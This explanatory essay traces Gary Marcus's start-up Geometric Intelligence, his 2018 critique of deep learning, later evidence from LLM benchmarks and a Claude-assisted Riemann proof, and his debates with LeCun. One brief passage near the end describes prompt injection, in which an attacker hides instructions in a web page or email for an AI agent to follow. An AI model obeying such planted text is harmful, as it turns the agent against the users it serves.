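# Geometric Intelligence's thesis and Gary Marcus's later critiques of deep learning

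## What did Geometric Intelligence bet on, and what did it show?

Geometric Intelligence was a New York company that tried to build machines that could learn from few examples. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, founded it in 2014 with Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida; and Douglas Bemis, who had recently earned a doctorate in neurolinguistics. They bet that a system combining rules with statistical learning would need far less data than deep learning, the method that then dominated artificial intelligence (AI). Uber, the ride-hailing company, bought the firm in December 2016 and built a research laboratory around its staff. Marcus stepped down as head of the laboratory three months later.

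Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting their connection weights to reduce errors on examples. Marcus had been criticising neural networks since the 1990s and became one of the field's best-known sceptics. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) listed ten concerns about the method. He later argued publicly with two of its pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, published the book *Rebooting AI*, launched a second company, Robust.AI, and campaigned for regulation. Geometric Intelligence was his first attempt to build an alternative, and the idea behind it came from a small experiment with binary numbers.

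### How a network learns, and where it fails

A neural network is in effect a large formula with adjustable numbers. Input units stand for things such as pixels or words, output units stand for answers, and layers of hidden units lie in between. The adjustable numbers are the weights on the connections between units. To train a network to read handwritten digits, a programmer feeds in an image of a 2 and compares the output with the label "2". An algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, most inputs produce roughly the right output. Marcus calls the learned relation between inputs and outputs a mapping. In speech recognition the mapping is from sounds to words, and in DeepMind's system for playing Atari games it was from screen pixels to joystick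 positions.

The difficulty comes with inputs that were not among the examples. In 1997 Marcus trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers for training. The networks then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, producing 14 when given 15.

Four binary digits are enough to show why. The even numbers from 0 to 14 are 0000, 0010, 0100 and so on up to 1110, and all of them end in 0. Take the simplest network for the job, with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each connected to four outputs. The last output is

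y₄ = s(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄)

where the w's are weights, b is a constant that training also adjusts, and s squeezes any sum into the range from 0 (off) to 1 (on). After each example, gradient descent changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η (t − y₄) xᵢ

where t is the correct answer and η is a small step size. (Some versions include a further positive factor, which makes no difference here.) During training x₄ is always 0, so the change to w₄ is always 0 too, however large the error. That weight keeps the small random value it started with. The correct answer for the last output is also 0 every time, so each error pushes b and the other three weights downwards until the unit stays off for all the examples.

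If training has left b at −4 and the first three weights at −1 each, while w₄ still has its starting value of 0.1, the input 15 (1111) gives a sum of −6.9. The function s turns that into about 0.001, so the last output is off. The other three outputs have learned to copy their digits, so they are on, and the result is 1110, or 14. Adding hidden layers doesn't fix this, because the weights leading out of the last input still never change and the last output unit still trains only on cases where the right answer is "off".

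Marcus describes this in terms of a training space, the region of possible inputs that the training examples span. The sixteen four-digit binary numbers form the corners of a four-dimensional cube, with the even numbers all on one face. If the programmer leaves 1010 out of training, the network can still copy it by interpolating, because 1010 lies on that face among the even numbers it was trained on. The number 15 (1111) lies off the face, so the network would have to extrapolate to copy it.

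The network's answer is consistent with its training data, because "copy the first three digits and write 0" fits the eight training examples exactly as well as "copy everything" does. People choose the second rule because they treat the digits as four instances of one thing, much as a schoolchild reads f(x) = x as holding for any x, while the network learns each digit separately. If a designer makes every output depend on its own digit through one shared weight and one shared constant, training on the first three digits also settles the fourth, and the network copies 15 correctly. Image-recognition networks already use a similar technique, called convolution, to treat a circle in one corner of a picture like a circle in another. The experiment is therefore best read as showing that a network's built-in assumptions determine how it extrapolates. Marcus later argued with LeCun, whose own work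 had made convolution standard, about how much a designer should build in.

### The evidence from infants

In 1999, Marcus, Vijayan, Bandi Rao and Vishton published an experiment in *Science* that tested whether people compute with variables as early as infancy. Seven-month-old infants listened for about two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" from an invented language. One group heard sentences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and another heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, like "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long each infant looked towards the source of the sound. The infants looked longer when the sentences followed the pattern they had not heard before.

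The design depended on testing infants with new syllables, because an infant who had learned only which syllable tends to follow which could not have applied that knowledge to them. A further experiment compared AAB with ABB. Both contain a doubled syllable, so infants could not have told them apart just by noticing a doubling. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants extract rules over variables, and they argued that a popular class of simple neural networks could not make the same distinction.

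Researchers who worked with such networks, then known as connectionists, answered within the year. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network to judge whether each syllable was the same as the one before it, then gave it the infants' task. The network distinguished the patterns in new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal already supplied the comparison the network needed, because somebody had to compute "same" or "different" to produce that signal. James McClelland and David Plaut argued more generally that how far a network generalises depends on how much its internal representations of new and old items overlap, and that a seven-month-old has had seven months of listening in which to form useful representations. In their view, looking times cannot show whether there is a rule inside the infant's head.

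This second reply seems to me harder to dismiss. It explains the infants' success by what they brought to the laboratory, but this is also a concession, because the simple networks of the time started with nothing comparable. The study establishes that infants generalise a pattern to new material after a very short exposure, but not how they do it.

Marcus came to his view partly by studying children's grammar. As a student of the psychologist Steven Pinker at MIT, he searched thousands of recordings of children's speech for errors like "breaked" and "goed". A child who says "goed" has probably applied a rule rather than copied an adult. *Can This Man Make AI More Human?*, MIT Technology Review's 2015 profile of Marcus and the company, presents this research as the background to his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*. The book argued that the mind learns from examples, somewhat as a neural network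 does, but also stores and manipulates rules, which allow it to draw conclusions from a few experiences. Computing with explicit variables and rules is called symbol manipulation, and a system that combines it with neural networks is called hybrid, or neurosymbolic.

### The company's thesis

The commercial version of the argument added a claim about where data would be scarce. Marcus (2016), in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions*, a talk from his time as chief executive, called the company's target "the problem of sparse data". Deep learning had succeeded where examples were plentiful. The image-recognition network that set off the boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable parameters and trained on roughly a million labelled pictures. DeepMind's Atari player could repeat a game as often as its programmers liked, with almost no expense or risk, and it had at most eighteen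 possible moves. A household robot has neither advantage, and some mistakes, such as putting the cat in the dishwasher, are too harmful for it to make even once.

Driving was the example with the most money behind it. Cars that did well in clear weather in Palo Alto had trouble with snow, and Marcus doubted that a car could handle a parade if it had rarely encountered one. Ghahramani made the same point about accidents, telling MIT Technology Review that no one can train a vehicle on a million real crashes. Probability, his speciality, offered one way to learn from less data. A probabilistic program might start with a high probability that a bird can fly and apply it to ostriches. Given that an adult ostrich weighs more than 200 pounds, it could then sharply lower its estimate without needing a large collection of ostrich pictures.

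The thesis therefore had two parts, one stronger than the other. Some real-world situations are too rare or too dangerous to collect data on in bulk, although simulation can supply some of the missing data. The comparison with children is a weaker guide to engineering. SiliconANGLE's *Uber buys Geometric Intelligence to expand its push into AI* (2016) quotes Marcus from a conference the year before: "I'd argue that children learn with small data." But a two-year-old who grasps a new word from one example has already had two years of sights and sounds, and has a brain shaped by evolution. The fair comparison is with a machine that has also learned a great deal beforehand, which is roughly what McClelland and Plaut had said about the infants.

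Marcus told MIT Technology Review that neuroscience still could not explain how children learn, and he did not propose to copy the brain. He hinted at a mixture of techniques, some compatible with deep learning. The company's team fitted such a mixture, with a cognitive scientist, a specialist in probability and a neurolinguist along with two researchers who worked with neural networks. Stanley worked on neuroevolution, the use of evolutionary search to design neural networks, and Jeff Clune was a deep learning researcher with similar interests.

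### What outsiders could check

The company made large claims for its method but said little about how it worked. In late 2015 Marcus told MIT Technology Review that its algorithms had done significantly better than deep learning in several tests, on tasks at which deep learning excels. He gave no figures and declined to describe the products because he feared that a company like Google would pick up the crucial insights. A year later, *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company* (Metz, 2016), in *Wired*, described a firm that vowed to surpass the deep learning systems of Google and Facebook but still would not describe its own technology. *Uber Acquires AI Firm Geometric Intelligence* (2016), in the trade publication Electronics360, reported that the company's software, XProp, could complete basic tasks with a quarter of the data that most programs require, but was still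 in development and not yet as accurate as programs trained on more data.

Data efficiency means how few examples a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Any learning program, including an ordinary deep network, can train on a quarter of the data if lower accuracy is acceptable. To show an advantage, XProp would have had to match a deep network's accuracy with fewer examples, or beat it when both had the same small number. The result also depends on how the competing network was trained. Engineers routinely expand a small set of pictures by adding shifted, mirrored and brightened copies, and a deep network trained without them is easier to beat. The figure of a quarter may have been accurate for particular tasks, but a reader cannot judge it without knowing the task, the accuracy reached and the details of the competing network.

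Fortune (2016) wrote at the time of the sale that the firm had reportedly never published research or offered a product, and that its value lay in its 15 people. The claim about research is slightly too broad, since Electronics360 mentions work by the staff on finding out what single neurons in a network respond to, but it holds for the company's own method. The only experimental result from the company that Marcus later put in print concerns someone else's technique, deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. He reports in a single sentence, without giving scores, that his team tested it on a slalom game and found much what the AI company Vicarious had found with the Atari game Breakout, where a trained player failed after small changes such as a shift in the height of the paddle. Even taken at face value, this result supports Marcus's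 criticism of deep learning but does not test the company's proposed alternative.

Secrecy is normal in a start-up, but other researchers pursued this idea openly. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program in *Science* that could learn a new handwritten character from a single example. Marcus told MIT Technology Review that he doubted the human mind works in quite the way the paper described, but he thought the approach pointed to an important goal, because in many situations large amounts of data do not exist. Other researchers could examine the program, repeat its tests and try to beat it, which they could not do with XProp.

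### Inside Uber

Jeff Holden, Uber's chief product officer, announced the purchase on 5 December 2016 in *Founding Uber AI Labs*. Uber made Geometric Intelligence's 15 employees the core of a new research division in San Francisco, but did not disclose the price. According to SiliconANGLE, the division was to work on estimating riders' locations and travel times as well as on self-driving cars. Marcus pointed out that for companies of Uber's scale, even small gains in efficiency could have a large effect on profit. This argument for the technology was more modest than the one about toddlers, and a more plausible reason for Uber to buy it.

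Marcus ran the laboratory for about three months. On 8 March 2017 he announced on Facebook that he was stepping down and would stay on as a special adviser. Reuters reported the announcement in *Head of Uber's Artificial Intelligence Labs Steps Down After Four Months* (2017), whose headline rounds the period up. The following week Uber made Ghahramani its chief scientist and put him in charge of the laboratory. For *Uber Just Promoted This Machine Learning Expert to Its Chief Scientist Role*, Marinova (2017) asked Uber about the circumstances of Marcus's departure and got no immediate reply. Nothing in these accounts suggests that XProp's performance had anything to do with his departure.

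The laboratory's later research stayed close to the interests of Stanley and Clune. For example, *Generative Teaching Networks* (2019), which they wrote with three colleagues, trained one neural network to produce artificial training data for others. A new network that learned from 4,096 of these synthetic images, fewer than a tenth as many as the standard set of handwritten digits contains, recognised real digits with 98.9% accuracy after 32 training steps, or about half a second. Many of the images looked nothing like digits. The synthetic data was mainly useful for comparing designs for new networks, where it made the search nine times faster.

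This resembles the old aim of learning more from less data, but the method still uses real data at an earlier stage, because the researchers tuned the generating network by repeatedly testing its student networks on real images. Once that tuning is done, the method saves computing time. It does not help with events for which no data exist, such as a parade that no one has filmed. Both the teacher and the students are ordinary deep networks trained by gradient descent, with no symbol manipulation. Uber wound the laboratory down in May 2020, in a round of cuts that also eliminated some 3,000 jobs.

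The best public clue to what the founders had in mind is a patent that Uber received that September. *System and method for optimizing indirect encodings in the learning of mappings* lists Ghahramani and Marcus (2020) as its inventors. In neural networks, an indirect encoding is a compact recipe that generates many weights at once instead of setting each one separately. Stanley had helped to invent several well-known methods of this type. In the four-digit example, a recipe such as "connect each input to the output in the same position, with the same strength" would set the fourth weight to match the three that the network had already learned, so an input of 15 would give an output of 15. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the patent covers XProp. Patent Leaderboard's *Zoubin Ghahramani* also lists a later family of patents, granted between 2021 and 2025, which Ghahramani holds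 with Bemis and Theofanis Karaletsos. CapEdge, a site that indexes company filings, summarises the first of them as a model with "a direct network and an indirect network", so at least part of the idea seems to have outlasted Marcus's time at Uber.

A patent doesn't show that an idea works better than the alternatives. There is no sign that anyone outside the company tested XProp against deep learning, or that Uber released it in a form that would have allowed such a test.

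## What does "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" argue, and how has it held up?

Marcus published his critique of deep learning on 2 January 2018, ten months after he stepped down as head of Uber's laboratory. He argued that deep learning works well when data are plentiful and new cases resemble the training examples, and becomes unreliable when either condition fails. Most of the paper builds on the idea of a training space, which came from his experiment with odd and even numbers. Marcus wrote that many of deep learning's problems, including its need for large amounts of data and the ease with which people can fool it, are extensions of its failure to generalise beyond that space.

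He did not want researchers to abandon deep learning. He compared it to a power screwdriver, a good tool that cannot replace a hammer or a wrench, and he wanted to combine it with symbol manipulation. His ten concerns were these:

| Concern | Marcus's example or reason |
|---|---|
| Data hunger | People can learn a new word from its definition, while networks work best with thousands of examples or more |
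| Weak transfer | A trained Atari player fails after small changes to the game |
| Hierarchical structure | Networks treat a sentence as a string of words, without clauses inside clauses |
| Open-ended inference | Reading systems find answers that a text states but struggle with those it only implies |
| Opacity | Networks have millions of parameters with no human-readable labels |
| Prior knowledge | A network that predicts whether towers will fall starts without Newton's laws |
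| Causation | Height and vocabulary rise together in children, but neither causes the other |
| A changing world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season |
| Trust | Vision systems mistook lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs |
| Engineering | Developers cannot guarantee how a system will behave on new data |

### The evidence in 2018

In Marcus's invented example, a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition can immediately say whether they have a schmister, and can work out that their parents probably no longer do. Marcus thought people do this by representing relations between variables, and he wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning abstractions from verbal definitions. He presented this as a thought experiment and reported no test of a network on it.

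Marcus supported his claim about weak transfer with experiments, chiefly Vicarious's tests on Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The system Vicarious tested, which used a newer DeepMind method, failed when the researchers changed the paddle's height or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. A popular video had credited DeepMind's earlier system with realising that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall, but someone who understood tunnelling would barely notice a higher paddle. The network had learned only which joystick movements suited which arrangements of pixels. Vicarious was promoting a rival method that coped with many of the changes, though Marcus noted that it apparently lacked the DeepMind system's ability to learn many different games.

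The broadest evidence came from reading comprehension. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen neural networks that answered questions by picking out words in a passage. One passage was about Super Bowl quarterbacks, and the correct answer was John Elway. When Jia and Liang added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in the fictional "Champ Bowl XXXIV", one network answered "Jeff Dean". Such distractor sentences cut mean accuracy across the sixteen networks from 75% to 36%.

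"Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" draws very little on Geometric Intelligence's work. It mentions the company once, for the slalom result, and reports nothing about XProp. Its main argument is much older. Marcus introduced the idea of the training space in 1998, developed the case for variables and rules in *The Algebraic Mind* in 2001, and applied it to deep learning in *The New Yorker* in 2012, where he predicted trouble with causes, logical inference and abstract ideas such as "sibling". The 2018 paper added evidence from other laboratories that much larger networks had the same weakness as earlier ones.

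### Dietterich and Sutton

Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine learning researcher, responded in a series of tweets. In the first, which TNW reproduced, he called the article disappointing and complained that Marcus barely addressed achievements such as machine translation. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) quotes his technical objection that deep learning learns representations as well as mappings. His example was machine translation, in which a network reads a sentence, represents it in memory and generates a sentence in another language, and does this better than any symbolic system had. Dietterich described deep learning as a new style of programming, in which engineers assemble reusable components and training determines the numerical values inside them.

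Marcus's paper already contained part of an answer. In it, he acknowledged that networks form their own intermediate representations and listed translation among deep learning's successes. He doubted only that those representations could capture sentence structure or carry over to unfamiliar cases. The larger disagreement was about where improvements would come from, and Dietterich was closer to right. Google researchers had published a new component, the transformer, the previous summer. Dietterich did not list it among his examples, but it is now part of nearly all large language models (LLMs), networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

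Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the general case against building human knowledge into machines in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Over seventy years of AI research, he wrote, researchers had repeatedly built in what they knew about a subject, which helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and eventually a method based on search and learning overtook theirs because it could use more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He named space and objects among the things designers should not build in, whereas Marcus had recommended studying how infants represent space, time and objects as a source of ideas for AI.

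Sutton's history is a persuasive argument against hand-built knowledge, but a weaker one against hybrids in general. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined neural networks with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. Sutton counts computer Go as a victory for search and learning. Marcus considers AlphaGo a hybrid because tree search is a symbolic technique from the 1950s. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the evidence from later systems can also be read either way.

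### What later systems overtook

Deep learning soon passed the schmister test. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3, an early LLM, definitions of made-up words and asked it to use them in sentences. Given a definition of "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, it wrote a sensible sentence about an excited little sister. Its weights did not change, since the definition was part of the text it was continuing.

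Marcus also raised questions about common sense, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried such problems with deep learning, and he took them as a sign that AI needed entirely different tools in addition to it. Current chatbots answer these questions easily. They also draw inferences from what a text leaves unsaid, so his concern about reading mostly no longer applies.

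Progress on sentence structure took longer. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. They trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, but taught them "jump" only by itself. On commands such as "jump twice", the best network got about 1% right. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer did far better after training on a long series of small puzzles, each with its own invented words and rules. The puzzles gave it practice in working out a new word from a few examples and combining it with others. It then did about as well as people on new puzzles and got more than 99% right on the "jump" test. It still failed completely when the correct answer was longer than any in training.

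These results support Marcus's criticism of deep learning more than his proposed solution. Ordinary training left a gap, but Lake and Baroni closed much of it by changing the training, without adding symbolic components.

### What changed form

An LLM can learn a word from one definition, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, whereas a child learns a language from fewer than 100 million words. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition begun in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer to test how much of this difference is necessary. The organisers reported that the winning networks in the first round beat models trained on trillions of words in a set of tests of grammar and language understanding. In the 2024 round, they found that entries using more computation tended to score higher.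 One way to use more computation is to run the same text through the network many times, which is not how a child learns.

Models trained on little data therefore did better than most of the field had assumed they could, as Geometric Intelligence had bet, but the winners were transformers with no explicit rules. The tests also cover much less than a twelve-year-old knows about the world, and the leading commercial models still depend on enormous amounts of text.

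The concern about transfer is now about how well models handle unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet, whom Marcus quoted at the head of the 2018 paper, created a series of tests to measure this. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so a player must discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

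This is strong evidence against any fixed limit on how well deep learning can handle novelty. It is weaker evidence that the problem has gone away, because developers had eight months in which they could have widened the training space by training models on similar games. The thirty-point difference between the two setups also shows how much performance depends on the software around the network.

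The paper's criticism about causation also needs updating. A chatbot can explain that children grow taller and learn more words because they are getting older, but it learned this from people who had already worked out the cause. Finding a new cause takes experiments or prior assumptions, for people as well as models. The paper also criticized deep learning for assuming a largely stable world. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so developers let it search for recent information.

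Distractor sentences have become a security problem. In 2024 researchers at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. One problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Prompt injection is a more serious version, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email in the hope that an AI agent will follow it. The agent then has to work out which of the text it reads contains instructions it should obey.

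Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), reopened the argument about extrapolation. The researchers gave puzzles of increasing size to models that write out their reasoning before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the stack grew, even when the researchers supplied the algorithm.

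Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits and that some of the original paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked for a short program to print the Tower of Hanoi moves, the models wrote one that worked. The output limit does not explain every failure, since ten disks need only 1,023 moves, but small errors could explain the rest. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²³) of completing all 1,023, and with fifteen disks the chance is practically zero. An ordinary program does not make such errors. The models could express the algorithm but needed symbolic software to carry it out reliably, which is a better argument for hybrid systems than for the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall.

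### What still stands

The paper's criticisms of deep learning's opacity, trustworthiness and difficulty to engineer with have held up best. Researchers can now identify what some parts of a network respond to, but they still cannot fully explain why a large model produced a particular answer, and without such an explanation they have little basis for guaranteeing its behaviour. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) gave examples of things people can usually do but machines still struggle with, the first of which was not making things up.

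Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch graded the work by hand against that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks the models relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. The sample is narrow because the tasks and graders came from one organisation. Even so, the results show the gap Marcus described between benchmark scores and dependable work. The errors are now those of a mediocre researcher, though, and are far less basic than mistaking a turtle for a rifle.

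### The wall as a forecast

Marcus turned the critique into a forecast in his essay for Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). His target was the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published two years earlier. They had found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as the model, its data and its computing power grow. For model size alone the relation was roughly

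L ∝ N^(−0.076)

where L is the error and N the number of parameters, so each doubling of N cuts the error by about 5%. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that an observed trend can stop. He suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by three to one.

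Scott Alexander objected on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that later versions of GPT had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus replied that individual answers had improved but that the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had not. No number of correct answers could refute this reply. Marcus later accepted a firmer test when he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage set ten concrete challenges at the end of 2024.

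In March 2024, Marcus judged the essay "right on the money" in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, and said he would only update the examples and slightly soften the title. He was generous to himself in places. For example, he said there had been no commercial rollout of self-driving cars, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

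The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 seemed to help Marcus's case. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found it marginally better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. Marcus wrote in *The New York Times* that it had fallen short, in an essay excerpted by RealClearMarkets as *The Fever Dream of Superintelligence Is Breaking* (2025). Simanaitis (2025), in *RETHINKING A.I. PART 2*, quotes the essay's main prediction, that neurosymbolic AI "may well eclipse pure scaling" by the end of the decade. In a September 2025 post quoted by Mind Matters (2025), Marcus wrote that doubt about whether scaling LLMs would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like flexibility across domains, had gone mainstream.

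Marcus was right that GPT-5 disappointed people, but that disappointment was a poor guide to the following year, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. His narrower claim, that scaling alone would not produce AGI, is harder to judge because developers stopped relying on scale alone. They trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them work longer on each problem, and gave them search engines and the ability to run programs. These tools are symbolic software, as Marcus wanted, while the longer training and working time fit the learning and search that Sutton recommended.

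### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, mathlib, confirmed the proof the day after its release.

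Two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that it depended heavily on Lean, which he described as a special-purpose symbolic AI system, and on mathlib, to which people had contributed over two million lines of formal mathematics. He compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

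Marcus is right that Lean manipulates symbols, so Claude and Lean together are a hybrid system. Lean's checking matters because language models tend to bridge gaps in long proofs with plausible filler, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) in July. He thought at the time that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. When a checker rejects filler, the model can try again until the step holds.

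But while Lean can check a proof and automate routine steps, it does not supply the central ideas of a proof like this. Anthropic described an earlier result, from August 2026, in which Claude first produced new findings about the Riemann zeta function and then worked with a staff member to formalize them in Lean, while two mathematicians examined the original argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying of the later proof that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A neural network was therefore doing abstract, many-step inference, which Marcus in 2018 had assigned to the symbolic part of a hybrid system.

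The comparison with brute force also looks weaker than it did at first. Marcus repeated Alpöge's statement that the proof would fill 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later admitted that this figure was a joke, and Landymore puts the length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge also wrote that most of the proof was probably unnecessary, so its length is poor evidence of brute force.

It is still unclear whether the method will work outside mathematics. Marcus expects little, because formal verification is much less straightforward in other fields. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the method needs a dependable test, but they disagree about how much important work has one. Software often does, because a programmer can run it and see whether it passes,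 but Epoch AI had to grade its research tasks by hand.

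## What did Marcus, LeCun and Bengio disagree about?

Marcus debated Yann LeCun in New York in October 2017 and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal in December 2019. LeCun and Bengio both thought the networks of the time needed new ideas to reach human-level AI, so the debates were about which ideas to add. Marcus and LeCun argued over how much a designer should build into a machine before it starts to learn, while the debate with Bengio was over whether reasoning needs explicit symbols.

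### LeCun and innate structure

The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, announced the New York debate as a new round of an old argument in cognitive science. Nativists hold that the brain relies on a great deal of inborn machinery for particular domains, while empiricists think general learning mechanisms do most of the work. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, put the issue as a formula:

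cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights. It can't have zero a, because a learner with no starting assumptions has no reason to generalise one way rather than another.

At the debate Marcus listed ten things he thought AI would need. They included representations of objects, operations over variables, a grasp of places and paths, causality, and the difference between a kind of thing and an individual of that kind. He later called the absence of time from the list a glaring omission. About half the list came from *The Algebraic Mind* and the rest from Elizabeth Spelke's research on infants. The moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun answered that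 none of the ten had to be innate.

Most of Marcus's evidence came from studies of children. Newborns can tell speech from closely matched artificial sounds, for example, and deaf children can invent language with no direct model to copy. He also used animals. A baby ibex can climb a cliff soon after birth, a skill it could hardly learn by trial and error when a fall could kill it. Some objected that evolution is itself a kind of learning, and he answered that it produces creatures with knowledge already built in. This is a good case that children and ibexes start with a lot built in, but a machine can practice in simulation and fail a million times without harm. Marcus accepted that whether AI needs similar machinery was an open question.

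LeCun explained his view more fully in February 2018, in a discussion at Stanford with the computational linguist Christopher Manning. See (2018) reports in *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* that he called structure a "necessary evil". He argued that any structure embodies assumptions that will be wrong for some of the data. He thought even convolution, his most famous contribution, only made training faster, and that a network without it would work as well. He also thought the brain learns to detect edges without convolution's built-in weight sharing.

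LeCun wanted machines to learn by predicting "everything from everything", with no labels or set task, instead of relying on innate structure. For example, a network watching a video of a ball rolling behind a sofa will predict the next few seconds better if it has learned that the ball still exists. On this view, a network learns about objects, space and time by becoming good at prediction, so designers don't need to build that knowledge in.

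### The AlphaGo Zero argument

Two weeks after the debate, DeepMind published a paper on AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself. The researchers wrote that it started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate, but Marcus thought its design showed otherwise.

The program's neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p(a) for each possible move a, and a forecast v of the result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The share of its attention that the search gives to each move, π(a), is usually a better guide than the network's own first guess. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the weights to reduce

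(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term shrinks as the network gets better at forecasting the winner, and the other term shrinks as its guesses approach the search's choices.

The network therefore learns from targets that human-designed machinery helps to produce. The rules of Go determine the legal continuations and the result z, and the tree search produces π. DeepMind's programmers supplied both the rules and the search, along with convolutional layers and a routine that exploited the symmetry of the board. The search also made the program stronger during play. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, DeepMind put the full program at 5,185 and the network without search at 3,055.

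Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which received only the screen, the score and the joystick moves. He inferred that the Atari system could not have mastered Go and that AlphaGo Zero's extra structure explained part of its success. He also suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

One reply is that the structure was slight. The rules of Go fit on a page and contain no strategy, and DeepMind had said that the program was given the basic rules. "Without human knowledge" is a fair description if it means without expert games or advice, but "tabula rasa" is not a fair description.

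Another reply is that a system can learn some of this structure, and DeepMind soon showed how much. AlphaZero dropped the symmetry routine and still won 60 of 100 games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. MuZero followed in 2019 and learned its own model of how a game unfolds. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had predicted that one system for both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing system had. MuZero needed less than AlphaZero in one important respect, because it did not use a simulator of the rules. The programmers still told it which moves were legal in the current position, and it kept the tree search and the convolution.

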